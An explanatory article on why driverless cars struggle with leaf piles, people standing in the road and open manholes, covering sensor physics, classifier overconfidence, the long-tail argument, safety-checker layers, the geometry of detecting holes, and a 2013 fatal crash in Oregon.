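# How driverless cars misjudge leaf piles, people standing in the road and missing manhole covers

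## Three kinds of road hazard and how a driving system sees them

An automated driving system is the sensors and software that steer, accelerate and brake a car in place of a human driver. In several American cities, such cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by July 2026. Almost all of that driving is ordinary, and developers have trained the software on vast numbers of cars, cyclists, traffic lights and people on pavements. The software has trouble with unexpected things and things it cannot classify, such as a large pile of leaves, a person suddenly standing in the road or a manhole without its cover.

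Sensors detect a leaf pile easily, but the data doesn't show whether the car can drive over it or whether it hides something, such as a kerbstone or a child. Every developer trains its software to detect people, but the software may still register a person late because a parked van hid them, because they are crouching in a pose that is rare in the training data, or because it labels them a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next. A missing manhole cover leaves a hole in the road, so a detector designed to find objects has nothing to detect. Engineers call leaf piles and people positive obstacles because they rise above the road surface, and call an open manhole a negative obstacle because it lies below the surface, like a pothole or a pit.

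Filip Piękniewski (2017), an engineer in San Diego, raised the manhole problem in *What would an autonomous car do?*, a blog post of 19 January that year. The post showed a series of odd driving scenes he had painted, starting with an open manhole. He wrote that driving into one can end in disaster and asked whether a driverless car would figure that out. He posed the scenes as questions and did not test any car. He told Vice that he did not expect fixing each problem separately to help much, because the scenes were only samples of the "unknown unknowns" and a specific fix for each would not scale.

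### What the sensors record

Suppose a car is travelling down a street at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, with all three hazards about 40 metres ahead. It will reach them in just under three seconds. Many times a second, its sensors produce a frame, which is a set of readings from the same moment. Perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, starts from these frames.

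The camera records colour and brightness, and it is the only one of the usual sensors that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. It emits no light, so it depends on daylight or lamps and on contrast between an object and its background. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* explains that this is why a small dark animal on grey asphalt at night is hard for Tesla's cars, which have no lidar, to detect. A camera also has to infer distance from a flat picture, which can be misleading. At the Hot Chips conference, Waymo's Daniel Rosenband showed an image in which a red balloon floating in front of a traffic light looks like a red signal, according to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026).

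Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works in the dark and maps surfaces in three dimensions, with millimetre precision according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Fog and heavy rain scatter the pulses. The pulses also stop at the first surface they hit, so lidar can outline the leaf pile but can't detect what is underneath. Holes are difficult for both sensors for geometric reasons.

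Radar sends out radio waves, which get through fog, rain and dust far better than light does. It measures distance and also directly measures how fast a reflecting point is approaching or receding. Its picture is coarse, especially vertically, which has strongly affected how engineers use it.

### Why radar often ignores what stands still

To a radar on a moving car, the whole street appears to move. For a point that is fixed to the ground, the measured speed comes entirely from the car's own motion:

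v_r = −v · cos θ

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the point, and the minus sign means the point is getting closer. At 14 metres per second, a lamp post straight ahead gives a reading of −14, one at 60 degrees to the side gives −7, and one at 90 degrees gives zero. A moving object adds its own velocity, so its reading departs from this curve. In *RadarTrack* (2025), the software calculates the car speed implied by each reading and marks the point as static if this matches the car's real speed.

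A cruder method suppresses every velocity reading between −v and zero, whatever the angle. *RaMOD* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it also removes some slow road users heading the same way as the car. If the car is travelling at 14 metres per second, a cyclist straight ahead moving the same way at 5 metres per second has a reading of −9 and is removed along with the lamp posts.

Developers discard these returns because there are so many of them and radar distinguishes them poorly. The road surface, guard rails, signs and bridges all reflect radar. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) notes that automotive radar's narrow vertical angle makes it hard to tell whether a car would pass under an object or hit it. In test data recorded by comma.ai, overhead structures set off two of the ten emergency brakings in which the driver had not intervened.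 *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) excludes stationary detections from its analysis, reasoning that nobody can tell whether they come from a sensor artefact or from the ground. Production cars have also disregarded such detections. In a passage reproduced in *Super Cruise for everyone* (2018), the analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Ars Technica in 2018 that it was "pretty much universal" for cars to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds. He was talking about the driver assistance of that time, so his remark should not be taken to describe the robotaxis of 2026.

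In the example street, a person standing directly ahead gives a reading of −14, the same as a kerb. A person walking straight across the car's path gives nearly the same reading because they are moving sideways, and only the swing of their arms and legs distinguishes them from a static object. The leaf pile is also static and probably reflects weakly, so it could also be removed by another filter. *SAFERad* (2025) describes how engineers drop points that return little energy, because such points are more often noise.

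Driving systems don't have to discount radar returns from stationary objects. *NVRadarNet* (2022) describes an Nvidia neural network that uses only radar data to distinguish stationary cars from the stationary background. It can also detect pedestrians, even though they reflect radar poorly. A car that also has cameras and lidar does not depend on radar to detect a person standing in the road. Discounting stationary returns matters most in cars that have little else to check a doubtful camera reading against.

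### From detector to planner

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the conventional design as a chain of separate modules that each do one job. The system first works out where the car is, usually by comparing its sensor readings with a prior map, a detailed map made in advance. The map shows the lane as it was when surveyed, when the manhole on this street still had its cover.

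Next comes the detector. It takes in millions of pixels and laser points and passes on a short list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a category and a confidence value. Two operations hide in that list. Detection means registering that something is there, whatever it is. Classification means assigning it to a category such as person, vehicle or vegetation. A system can manage one and fail at the other, and even a correct category may be of little use. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, discuss a fallen tree across a road: its category, vegetation, is perfectly familiar, and the danger lies in where it is. The leaf pile is a close relative, with the added difficulty that most leaves on most roads are harmless. (What a classifier does with an unknown object, one that fits none of its categories, is a separate problem.)

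The detector discards whatever falls below a confidence threshold that someone has to set. A miss is a real hazard the detector fails to register, and a false alarm is a reaction to something harmless or absent. If a detector faces 100 real hazards and raises 120 alarms, 90 of them correct, its recall (the share of real hazards it catches) is 90 per cent and its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is 75 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might catch 97 hazards but raise 250 alarms, reducing its precision to 39 per cent.

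Braking for a false alarm can be dangerous. The Autopian describes a Li Auto L9 in China that braked hard at just under 50 mph as it passed under a billboard showing vans. According to the post that spread the video, a vehicle behind then ran into it. WardsAuto's *Countering the Phantom Braking Phenomenon*, which argues for high-resolution radar as the solution, lists manhole covers among the triggers of needless braking. A system tuned not to brake for manhole covers still needs some other way to react when one is missing.

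The detector passes its boxes to the tracker, which links boxes in successive frames into one moving object and estimates its velocity. The tracker drops boxes that do not recur, since a blip in a single frame is usually noise. If it waits for three frames at ten frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. A changing label can cause a longer delay. If the tracker starts a new track whenever the category changes, a person relabelled from pedestrian to cyclist has no history, and so no known direction.

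The prediction module uses the tracks to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. It no longer has the image, only a category, a position and a velocity for each one. The planner then picks a path through the area that perception has marked as drivable, and the control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. If perception has marked an open manhole as drivable road, the later modules have no data that would reveal the error.

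Dividing a driving system into modules lets engineers see which part failed and replace it. The weak point is where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this the interface problem: developers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with good driving. For example, a plain count of errors treats a missed car on the far side of a fence the same as a missed person in the lane.

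### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end system learns to drive directly from sensor data. As Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a single model takes in raw camera images, and in some designs lidar and radar data, and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers train all of the model together, using errors in the final driving to adjust every layer, including those that process the raw pixels. The model doesn't have to sort the scene into named categories, so in principle it could learn to steer around a dark disc in the asphalt without having a category for it.

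Whether the model learns this depends on its training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe in two phases. In the first, the model imitates human drivers. It becomes good at common scenes but stays weak on rare ones, because there are few or no examples and people react inconsistently. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the model for safe outcomes, often in simulated scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. This can fill gaps, but only for events that somebody thought to simulate or that the fleet happened to record. Nebot and Berrio Perez are still optimistic, and report that models trained on fleet data respond well to construction zones and unusual pedestrian behaviour. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility similarly told Tech Brew in February 2026 that end-to-end models help a car handle situations it has never encountered. These are expectations and early impressions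 from the road, not controlled comparisons on leaf piles or holes.

The term "end-to-end" is now used loosely, so a car with such a system may or may not produce a list of objects. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes systems that skip object detection entirely from those that learn it as a side task. Learning detection gives engineers something to inspect.

Tesla is the best-known user of this approach. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in 2024. Tesla also began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, and its Cybercab relies on eight cameras, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi with Tesla. Lambert's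 *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026) reports that Wayve's system is due in Mercedes-Benz cars within two years.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system with three components. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and produces both objects and learned features. A slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) handles scenes that need interpretation. The third component uses the output of both to make predictions and plan a path. Engineers can train all three together, as in an end-to-end system, but they keep the list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast with Tesla is easy to overstate.

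Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path and can reject it. Waymo says this layer tests for collisions, physical limits and breaches of traffic law. These checks should help with a person standing in the road, if the perception system has detected them. Their effect on a path across an open manhole is less clear, because there is nothing to collide with unless an earlier stage has marked the hole. Waymo says purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo advocates also favour a company with its head start, and regards the argument as unsettled.

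Companies in both camps limit their risk by restricting the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo began in Austin with a limited service area and widened it as results came in. Tesla has varied the closing time of its Austin service between 10 p.m. and midnight, and DonanımHaber reports that detecting objects in low light is among the main obstacles to longer hours. Such limits make sense because a system may well struggle in conditions it wasn't trained on. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a system trained only on sunny days that then has to drive in rain. The limits work for conditions that a company can foresee and exclude, such as darkness or motorways. But leaf piles, people who step into the road and manholes whose covers have been stolen are found on ordinary streets in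 good weather, which any useful operating domain for a city robotaxi would include.

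## Theory: why an unfamiliar object such as a leaf pile has no safe label

A classifier chooses from categories that its developers fixed before training. Suppose the categories are vegetation, road, car and person. For each pixel or object, the last layer of the neural network produces one number per category, called a score or logit. A high score means the input resembles the training examples of that category. There is no category for "none of these", so the classifier has to assign an unknown object to one of the four.

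### How a classifier spreads its probability

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for category k, and the sum runs over all four categories. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the four results add up to 1, or 100 per cent, whatever is in front of the car.

In an invented example, a leaf pile scores 2.0 for vegetation, 1.8 for road, 0.5 for car and 0.3 for person. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 6.05, 1.65 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum, 16.44, gives probabilities of about 45, 37, 10 and 8 per cent. Adding 5 to every score multiplies each exponential and the sum by about 148, so the probabilities don't change. They are therefore the same whether the pile strongly resembles both vegetation and road, as the higher scores mean, or doesn't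 resemble anything very much, as the lower ones mean.

Softmax can also assign a high probability to a category when the evidence for it is poor. If vegetation scores −3 and the other three categories score −7, the object is a bad match for all four, but vegetation still gets 95 per cent. That figure is the probability that the object is vegetation, given that it must belong to one of the four categories. A planner that ignores this condition will greatly overestimate the chance that the object is vegetation.

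Adding a fifth category called "other" may not solve the problem, because the network has to learn that category from examples, and developers can only supply examples they have thought of or happened to record. A network trained on mattresses, deer and ladders as "other" learns to recognize those objects but may still classify a leaf pile as road.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how poorly something fits the known categories. Two common ones use the raw scores before softmax has removed their overall level. The maximum-logit score takes the best match and reverses its sign:

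A = −max_k z_k

The energy score pools the evidence from every category:

E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

In both cases a higher value means a worse fit. The invented examples come out like this:

| Scores (vegetation, road, car, person) | Top softmax probability | Maximum-logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 45% | −2.0 | −2.80 |
| 7.0, 6.8, 5.5, 5.3 | 45% | −7.0 | −7.80 |
| −3, −7, −7, −7 | 95% | 3.0 | 2.95 |

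The last row looks the safest by softmax but the strangest by both anomaly scores. The car still needs a threshold above which it treats an object as unknown. A lower threshold misses fewer unknown objects but causes more false alarms.

These scores have a weakness that comes from training. Developers usually train a classifier by penalising wrong softmax probabilities, and those don't change when every score rises or falls together. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the overall level of the scores. Unfamiliar inputs often do produce lower scores, but nothing guarantees it, and a strange object that happens to share a texture with a known one can score highly. (How well the scores do on real road images is a matter for the benchmarks, which have their own section below.)

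A different method trains the network to report its evidence separately. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build on networks that output a positive number κ_k for each of K categories and define the uncertainty as

u = K / Σ_k κ_k

With four categories and κ equal to 1 for each, the uncertainty is 1, its value when there is no evidence. If the four κ values add up to 40, the uncertainty falls to 0.1, regardless of how the total is divided among the categories. The software then groups neighbouring pixels with high uncertainty into a single unknown object.

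Schmidt and colleagues also offer a definition of a corner case, the industry's term for a rare and difficult situation. Earlier definitions relied on lists of scenes that people find odd, and one such list includes traffic jams, although the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell work only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues call an input a corner case if the training data has almost no density there:

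P(x, y) ≈ 0

where x is the sensor reading, y is its correct label and P is their distribution in the training data. On this definition, a leaf pile could be a corner case for a car trained in Phoenix and quite ordinary for one trained in Portland. It also follows that a corner case stops being one as soon as developers add enough examples of it.

The definition works less well for a child inside the leaves. Schmidt and colleagues set aside what they call observability cases, in which the sensor reading doesn't contain the information that matters. Their example is a child who may come out from between parked cars. An anomaly score can't detect a danger that is absent from the data, so the system has to infer it from earlier frames or general knowledge.

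### Why leaves are hard even with the right label

Even if the classifier correctly gives vegetation a probability of 99 per cent, that doesn't establish whether the car can drive over the pile. Lidar measures where a surface is, but not how easily it gives way. A heap of dry leaves and a heap of rubble of the same shape return much the same distances, and a camera image provides only indirect evidence of the difference, through colour and texture.

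People who build off-road vehicles met this problem early, because a vehicle that avoids all plants can't cross a field. Morris (2016), in *Obstacles and foliage discrimination using lidar*, writes that foliage can appear in lidar data as a large impenetrable obstacle, even though a vehicle can often drive over it safely. Morris adds that real obstacles are much harder to detect next to or partly behind foliage, because the leaves add clutter and hide some of the outline.

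Morris's method compares neighbouring pixels in a depth image, which records distance instead of colour, to work out what the surface is like around each pixel. As the vehicle moves, the software adds up the evidence for foliage and for obstacles in overlapping cells of a map, without first having to find where a bush ends and a post begins. Morris reports high accuracy and compares the method with a simpler measure, the scatter of the laser points. Scatter is a sensible cue for a living bush because some pulses hit the outer leaves while others pass through the gaps and return from deeper inside.

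A raked pile is probably a harder case than a bush. The leaves lie flat on one another, rain packs them down, and few pulses get through, so the returns form a fairly smooth surface like that of a solid mound. Morris's second difficulty is also greatest here. Collecting evidence from several angles helps to find a post in a hedge, because the post usually shows through somewhere, but a child or a kerbstone completely under leaves isn't visible from any angle.

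### Forest Grove, 2013

A human driver met this situation on 20 October 2013 in Forest Grove, Oregon. According to Associated Press (2017), a teenager on her way home drove an SUV through leaves raked near the kerb on Main Street. It was shortly before 8:30 p.m., well after sunset. Two stepsisters, aged 6 and 11, were playing in the pile, and both died. The older girl's father had briefly gone indoors, according to KGW's *Forgiveness, no jail for woman who struck, killed girls in leaf pile*.

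The driver knew she was looking at a leaf pile. Her boyfriend, a passenger, had urged her to drive through it, according to *Oregon Appellate Ct*, a summary for defence lawyers (Werboff, 2017). Leaves covered part of the roadway and the strip beside it (Associated Press, *2nd Oregon News Minute from the AP*, 2013). Prosecutors called the crash an accident and said the leaves had probably hidden the girls (Associated Press, 2014).

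Even after hitting the girls, the people in the car didn't know what had happened. The driver felt a bump and drove on. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Document Adds Details On Driver, Boyfriend* (2013) describes an affidavit in which a detective reported finding no marks of braking or acceleration on the road. The boyfriend told him that they had heard a thud and learned about the children about fifteen minutes later from the driver's brother, who had been back to the scene.

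A court convicted her in January 2014 of failing to perform the duties of a driver towards injured people and sentenced her to three years' probation and 250 hours of community service. The Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the conviction in 2017 because there was no evidence that she knew, while still at the scene, that she had hit anyone. According to Willamette Law Online's *State v. Garcia-Cisneros* (2017), the law applies to a driver who knows of the accident and doesn't require someone who finds out later to go back.

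This case shows that a driver can classify a pile correctly and still make a fatal decision. It is a single case involving no automated car, so it can't show how often leaf piles hide people or what a robotaxi would have done. Even lidar would have measured only the outside of the pile. If a car's sensors had covered the street a minute earlier, they might have recorded two children near the leaves before losing track of them, which is the sort of earlier evidence Schmidt and colleagues have in mind. The tracker would have to keep that record long after the children were out of sight.

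### When driving through would be justified

Whether to drive through can be put as a comparison of expected costs. If p is the probability that driving through does serious harm, the car should do it only if

p × (cost of harm) < (cost of stopping or going round)

If we count killing or badly injuring someone as 10,000,000 units of harm and a short delay as 5 (both figures are invented), driving through is justified only if the probability p of killing or badly injuring someone is below 5 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 2,000,000.

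The limit is this strict because a fleet passes so many leaf piles that small risks add up. A thousand cars that each pass twenty piles a day for sixty days of autumn pass 1.2 million in total. If the risk at each pile were exactly 1 in 2,000,000, driving through every time would cause an average of 0.6 serious accidents a season. Stopping or going round every time would cost 6 million in delays, the same as 0.6 accidents at 10 million each.

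The average leaf pile may well pass this test. This is hard to check because nobody counts the piles that people drive through without incident. Either way, the car has to judge the particular pile in front of it, and a pile outside a family house with a rake leaning on the fence carries a different risk from one on a forest road in the rain.

The classifier doesn't supply p, because it divides 100 per cent between vegetation, road, car and person and has no label for "vegetation with a person inside". Developers could train a separate network to estimate the chance of harm, but its estimates would have to be well calibrated, meaning that harm follows in about 10 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 10 per cent chance. Engineers can check this fairly easily for common events, but very rare ones require an enormous amount of data. A standard statistical rule of thumb is that if something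 has never happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of less than 1 in 2,000,000, a developer would need about six million harmless drive-throughs of comparable piles.

In practice the car is likely to underestimate the risk. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that machine learning tends to be over-confident in situations it hasn't trained for. Engineers are working on the problem, but he considers it far from solved. If a car estimated the risk at 1 in 5,000,000 when it was really 1 in 50,000, it would drive through a pile it should have avoided. Waymo's recall over a utility pole, covered with the fleet records below, suggests that a planner can also misjudge the harm when no children are hidden.

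The figure of 5 covered only a delay, but a needless stop can also cause a crash. The Li Auto that braked for a billboard was reportedly hit from behind. Suppose a hard stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a rear-end collision that costs 50,000. That adds 5 to the expected cost of stopping and doubles the threshold for p to 1 in 1,000,000. In dense, fast traffic, the chance of a collision might be 1 in 100. The expected cost of stopping is then 505, and driving through is the better choice if p is below about 1 in 20,000. The better choice for the same pile can therefore change with the traffic behind the car.

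Much also depends on how early the car starts to brake. At 14 metres per second, it can stop within 40 metres by slowing at about 2.5 metres per second squared, which a following driver can easily match. If it doesn't brake until the pile is 15 metres away, it must slow at about 6.5 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. Slowing at once has little downside, even if the system can't identify the pile, and may give it time to detect that the next lane is free.

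### The argument from the long tail

Koopman's best-known argument is that there are too many problems for developers to solve each one the way they could solve leaf piles, by collecting ten thousand examples and training on them. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, makes the case with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

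In his first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In his second world there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles. In the same test, the developers find only about 1,000 kinds, or 1 per cent. If they fix all of those, some 99,000 remain, and the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, compared with every million miles before the repairs.

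By this arithmetic, Waymo would have encountered fewer than 300 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in its 270 million driverless miles. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles. Statisticians call a distribution with this much of its weight in rare events heavy-tailed, and people in the industry call the rare events the long tail. Koopman's numbers are illustrations, and in 2018 he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide that applied it to real roads. Nobody has measured how many kinds of surprise there are, and it isn't obvious how to count them.

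Koopman has since added some reasons for pessimism. Many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting against a fixed pole or a construction worker about to turn the sign round, and the car should behave differently in each case. He also argues that anything missing from the training data can cause a failure, even if it is common in the world. His own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included no rain or construction zones.

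He also doubts that retraining reliably fixes a fault once developers know about it. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. His explanation, which he calls speculation, is that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end systems.

### Can more data and larger models generalise?

Koopman's second world assumes that each repair fixes one kind of surprise and leaves the other 99,999 alone. The best reply to him is that machine learning doesn't usually work like that. A network that learns to deal with leaf piles has probably learned something about grass cuttings, straw and heaps of snow as well. Suppose each repair also covers 49 related kinds, with no overlap. Repairing the thousand kinds seen in testing then takes care of 50,000, and the car goes two million miles between surprises. If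 each repair covers a hundred kinds, no surprises are left. The disagreement is largely about how many kinds each repair covers, and arguing about how many rare events there are can't settle that.

The same reply applies to combinations. There may be millions of ways to combine a person, a pole and a sign, but a model that has learned what all three are, and how people use poles and signs, wouldn't need training examples of every combination. Large models also learn from far more than driving. Images and text from the internet very likely include photographs of children jumping into leaves, which a fleet could drive for years without recording. Nebot and Berrio Perez are similarly optimistic about models trained on fleet data. Koopman accepts that developers don't have to catch every edge case, only enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, but he thinks that is easily a decade away, if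 it can be done at all.

With more driving data, a model could wrongly learn that leaf piles are safe to drive through. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets will probably never see the grand prize, and will have no evidence that it exists. Human drivers often go through leaves, almost always without harm. A model that imitates them learns to do the same, and each additional harmless example strengthens the habit. General knowledge from text and images could correct this, but only if it influences the driving at the right moment. A later section covers experiments on whether models that describe road scenes in words can do this.

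Companies use people to help when a car can't identify an object. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* describes an unidentifiable object in the road that could be an empty plastic bag, a heavy package or a person in fancy dress. A remote operator can look at the camera image and tell the car what to do. Koopman considers such operators essential for now, but the car has to detect that it needs help, and it won't request any if its classifier is over-confident. Even when it does, the operator may take tens of seconds or longer to understand the scene. With a leaf pile, the operator also sees only leaves, but can apply some common sense about where children play and tell the car to go round.

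### Avoiding obstacles without naming them

The other reply to Koopman is that a car doesn't need to recognise everything. If it never drives into anything solid, it doesn't matter whether the object is a mattress, a moose or something nobody has seen before. Koopman recommended a related design in his 2018 talk, in which a complicated "doer" drives the car and a much simpler "checker", built from conventional software, blocks unsafe actions.

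*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this idea for obstacle detection. It examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system hadn't detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. In all four, it would have been enough to detect that something was there and brake, even without a correct label.

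Their mathematical argument is short. Let O_1 to O_M be the areas of road that the M obstacles occupy. The car is safe if its position x_t at every moment t satisfies

x_t ∉ O_1 ∪ O_2 ∪ … ∪ O_M

The condition uses only the combined area of the obstacles, so the car doesn't need to tell them apart or identify them. Bansal and colleagues claim only that a car can avoid a collision without labels. They accept that labels help predict movement and plan a smooth route.

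The safety layer uses a lidar algorithm with no neural network. It works up each vertical column of laser points from the ground and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the upper point belongs to an obstacle. Because the rule is so simple, the researchers could prove how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. From this they derived a maximum safe speed:

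v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of a hundredth of a second and about 21 metres to stop in, the limit was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h.

The researchers then tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting each obstacle again in every frame. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the algorithm's detections and left 163 possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none, because in 153 cases the dataset's own box was too big or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into several pieces. In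 simulation, they deleted the main system's detections of a stationary vehicle ahead. Below the speed limit, the car did just as well as one that had braked from the first instant.

This strongly supports the claim about unknown objects, within limits. The researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, the weather was clear, and the simulation used only one kind of scene. The proof covers misses but not false alarms, and it leaves out the parts of the algorithm that reduce false alarms. In one simulated run, the safety layer caused some extra braking for a vehicle in the next lane.

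Better testing wouldn't solve the problem of leaf piles. The guarantee assumes that obstacles are solid and that the car should avoid them, but a leaf pile looks solid to lidar and is usually harmless. The algorithm would also miss some piles, because it classifies slopes of less than 10 degrees as ground, and leaves spread by wind and tyres can be that flat. Low heaps might not register until the car is close.

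When the safety layer detects a leaf pile, it brakes only if the main system has failed to register the pile. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this rule with a deer that jumps into the road. Once the main system has detected the deer, the safety layer does not intervene, even if the car then hits it, because hitting the deer might be better than swerving into traffic. The safety layer would also not intervene if the main system detected a leaf pile, labelled it vegetation and decided to drive through. Forest Grove was a failure of this kind, because the driver had seen the pile and chosen to go through it.

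A stricter layer could keep the car from touching anything that looks solid. Bansal and colleagues point out that a car that avoids a wall also avoids whatever is behind it, and the same reasoning would protect a child under the leaves. But the car would then have to stop or go round every heap in an autumn street, with all the drawbacks of needless braking. Its designers would have to teach the layer to recognise leaves so that the car could drive through harmless piles, and the layer would then no longer protect a child hidden in one.

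## Theory: how a hole in the road looks to cameras and lidar

A safety layer that brakes for anything solid offers little protection against an open manhole. Most research on detecting holes comes from off-road robotics, where ditches and drop-offs are common, and developers of road vehicles have had less reason to work on the problem. *Positive and Negative Obstacle Detection using the HLD Classifier* (Morton and Olson, 2011) states that a robot driving between the lane markings of a maintained road can assume it won't meet a dangerous negative obstacle, meaning a hole or drop-off. This assumption is nearly always correct, but it fails when someone has stolen a manhole cover.

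### How small the opening looks

Suppose a sensor is at height h above a flat road, and the near edge of a hole of length w is at distance R. The line from the sensor to the near edge slopes down at about h/R radians, and the line to the far edge at about h/(R + w). The opening fills the angle between them:

θ_hole ≈ h/R − h/(R + w) = h·w / (R(R + w)) ≈ h·w/R²

An object of height H at the same distance fills about

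θ_object ≈ H/R

At twice the distance, the object looks half as tall, but the hole looks only a quarter as tall. Larson (2011), in *Off-road obstacle classification and traversability analysis in the presence of negative obstacles*, uses the same formula for ditches and says some are nearly impossible to detect from far away.

The near edge also hides most of the inside. A line that just clears it continues downwards and meets the far wall at a depth of

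d ≈ h·w/R

and everything below that point is out of view. The table applies these formulas to a roof sensor 1.9 m above the road and a manhole 0.6 m across, with an object 0.6 m tall for comparison.

| Distance to near edge | Angle filled by the hole | Angle filled by the object | Visible depth of far wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.04° | 0.86° | 2.9 cm |
| 30 m | 0.07° | 1.15° | 3.8 cm |
| 22 m | 0.13° | 1.56° | 5.2 cm |
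| 15 m | 0.28° | 2.29° | 7.6 cm |

Only the hole's length along the road shrinks in this way. At 30 metres, its width still spans 1.15 degrees, so the round opening looks like an ellipse about 16 times as wide as it is high.

The 22-metre row matters most because that is roughly the stopping distance from 30 mph. At 13.4 metres per second, a car that takes half a second to react travels 6.7 metres before it starts to brake, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 15 metres. To stop in time, the car has to detect the hole while the opening fills no more than 0.13 degrees and about 5 cm of the far wall is visible.

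Five centimetres of wall is also too little to show how deep the hole is. A pothole 10 cm deep and a shaft several metres deep look the same until the car is about 11 metres away, when the sensor can first see below 10 cm. The sensor would have to be 57 cm from the edge to see the bottom of a 2-metre shaft, and by then the front of the car would be over the hole.

### Beams and pixels

Larson's larger test vehicle used the Velodyne HDL-64E, a lidar that sends out 64 beams over a vertical range of 26.8 degrees, so neighbouring beams are a little over 0.4 degrees apart on average. From a height of 1.9 metres, if one beam hits the road 30 metres ahead, the next hits it at 34 metres, and the manhole fits easily between them. In any one frame, the chance that a beam enters the opening is about one in six, and a beam that does enter produces a row of about five points at most. A beam is certain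 to enter the opening only when the car is within about 12 metres.

Resolution across the road is much less of a problem. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which analyses a lidar on the roof of a car, calculates that an obstacle 75 metres away has to be only 17 cm wide for the beams to register it. A manhole is more than three times that width.

Newer lidars than the HDL-64E have beams that are closer together. But because the angle the hole spans shrinks with the square of the distance, a lidar needs beams four times as close together to detect the hole from twice as far away. With a spacing of 0.1 degrees, at least one beam would enter the hole from about 25 metres away. That is just outside the stopping distance, and many trackers would treat a few odd points from a single beam as noise.

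Cameras have finer resolution. In an illustrative colour camera with 2,000 rows of pixels over 40 degrees, each row covers 0.02 degrees. The manhole fills three or four rows at 30 metres and about 14 at 15 metres. Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, are coarser. *Unmanned ground vehicle perception using thermal infrared cameras* (Rankin, Huertas and colleagues, 2011), a review of ten years of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives about 0.064 degrees per row for one of the better uncooled models of the time. With that model, the manhole would fill about one row at 30 metres.

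The car's motion also blurs the image. Rankin and colleagues calculate that the same camera must pitch at less than 2.5 degrees per second to keep the blur below half a pixel. A bump could easily make it pitch faster, and half a pixel of blur is a lot when the hole is only one pixel high.

### What this means for speed

Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the hole's angle shrinks with the square of distance, so the resolution a sensor needs rises with nearly the fourth power of speed. At 60 mph, the car in the example would need about 73 metres to stop. At that distance, the manhole fills 0.012 degrees, about an eleventh of its angle at 22 metres, while the 0.6-metre object still fills almost half a degree.

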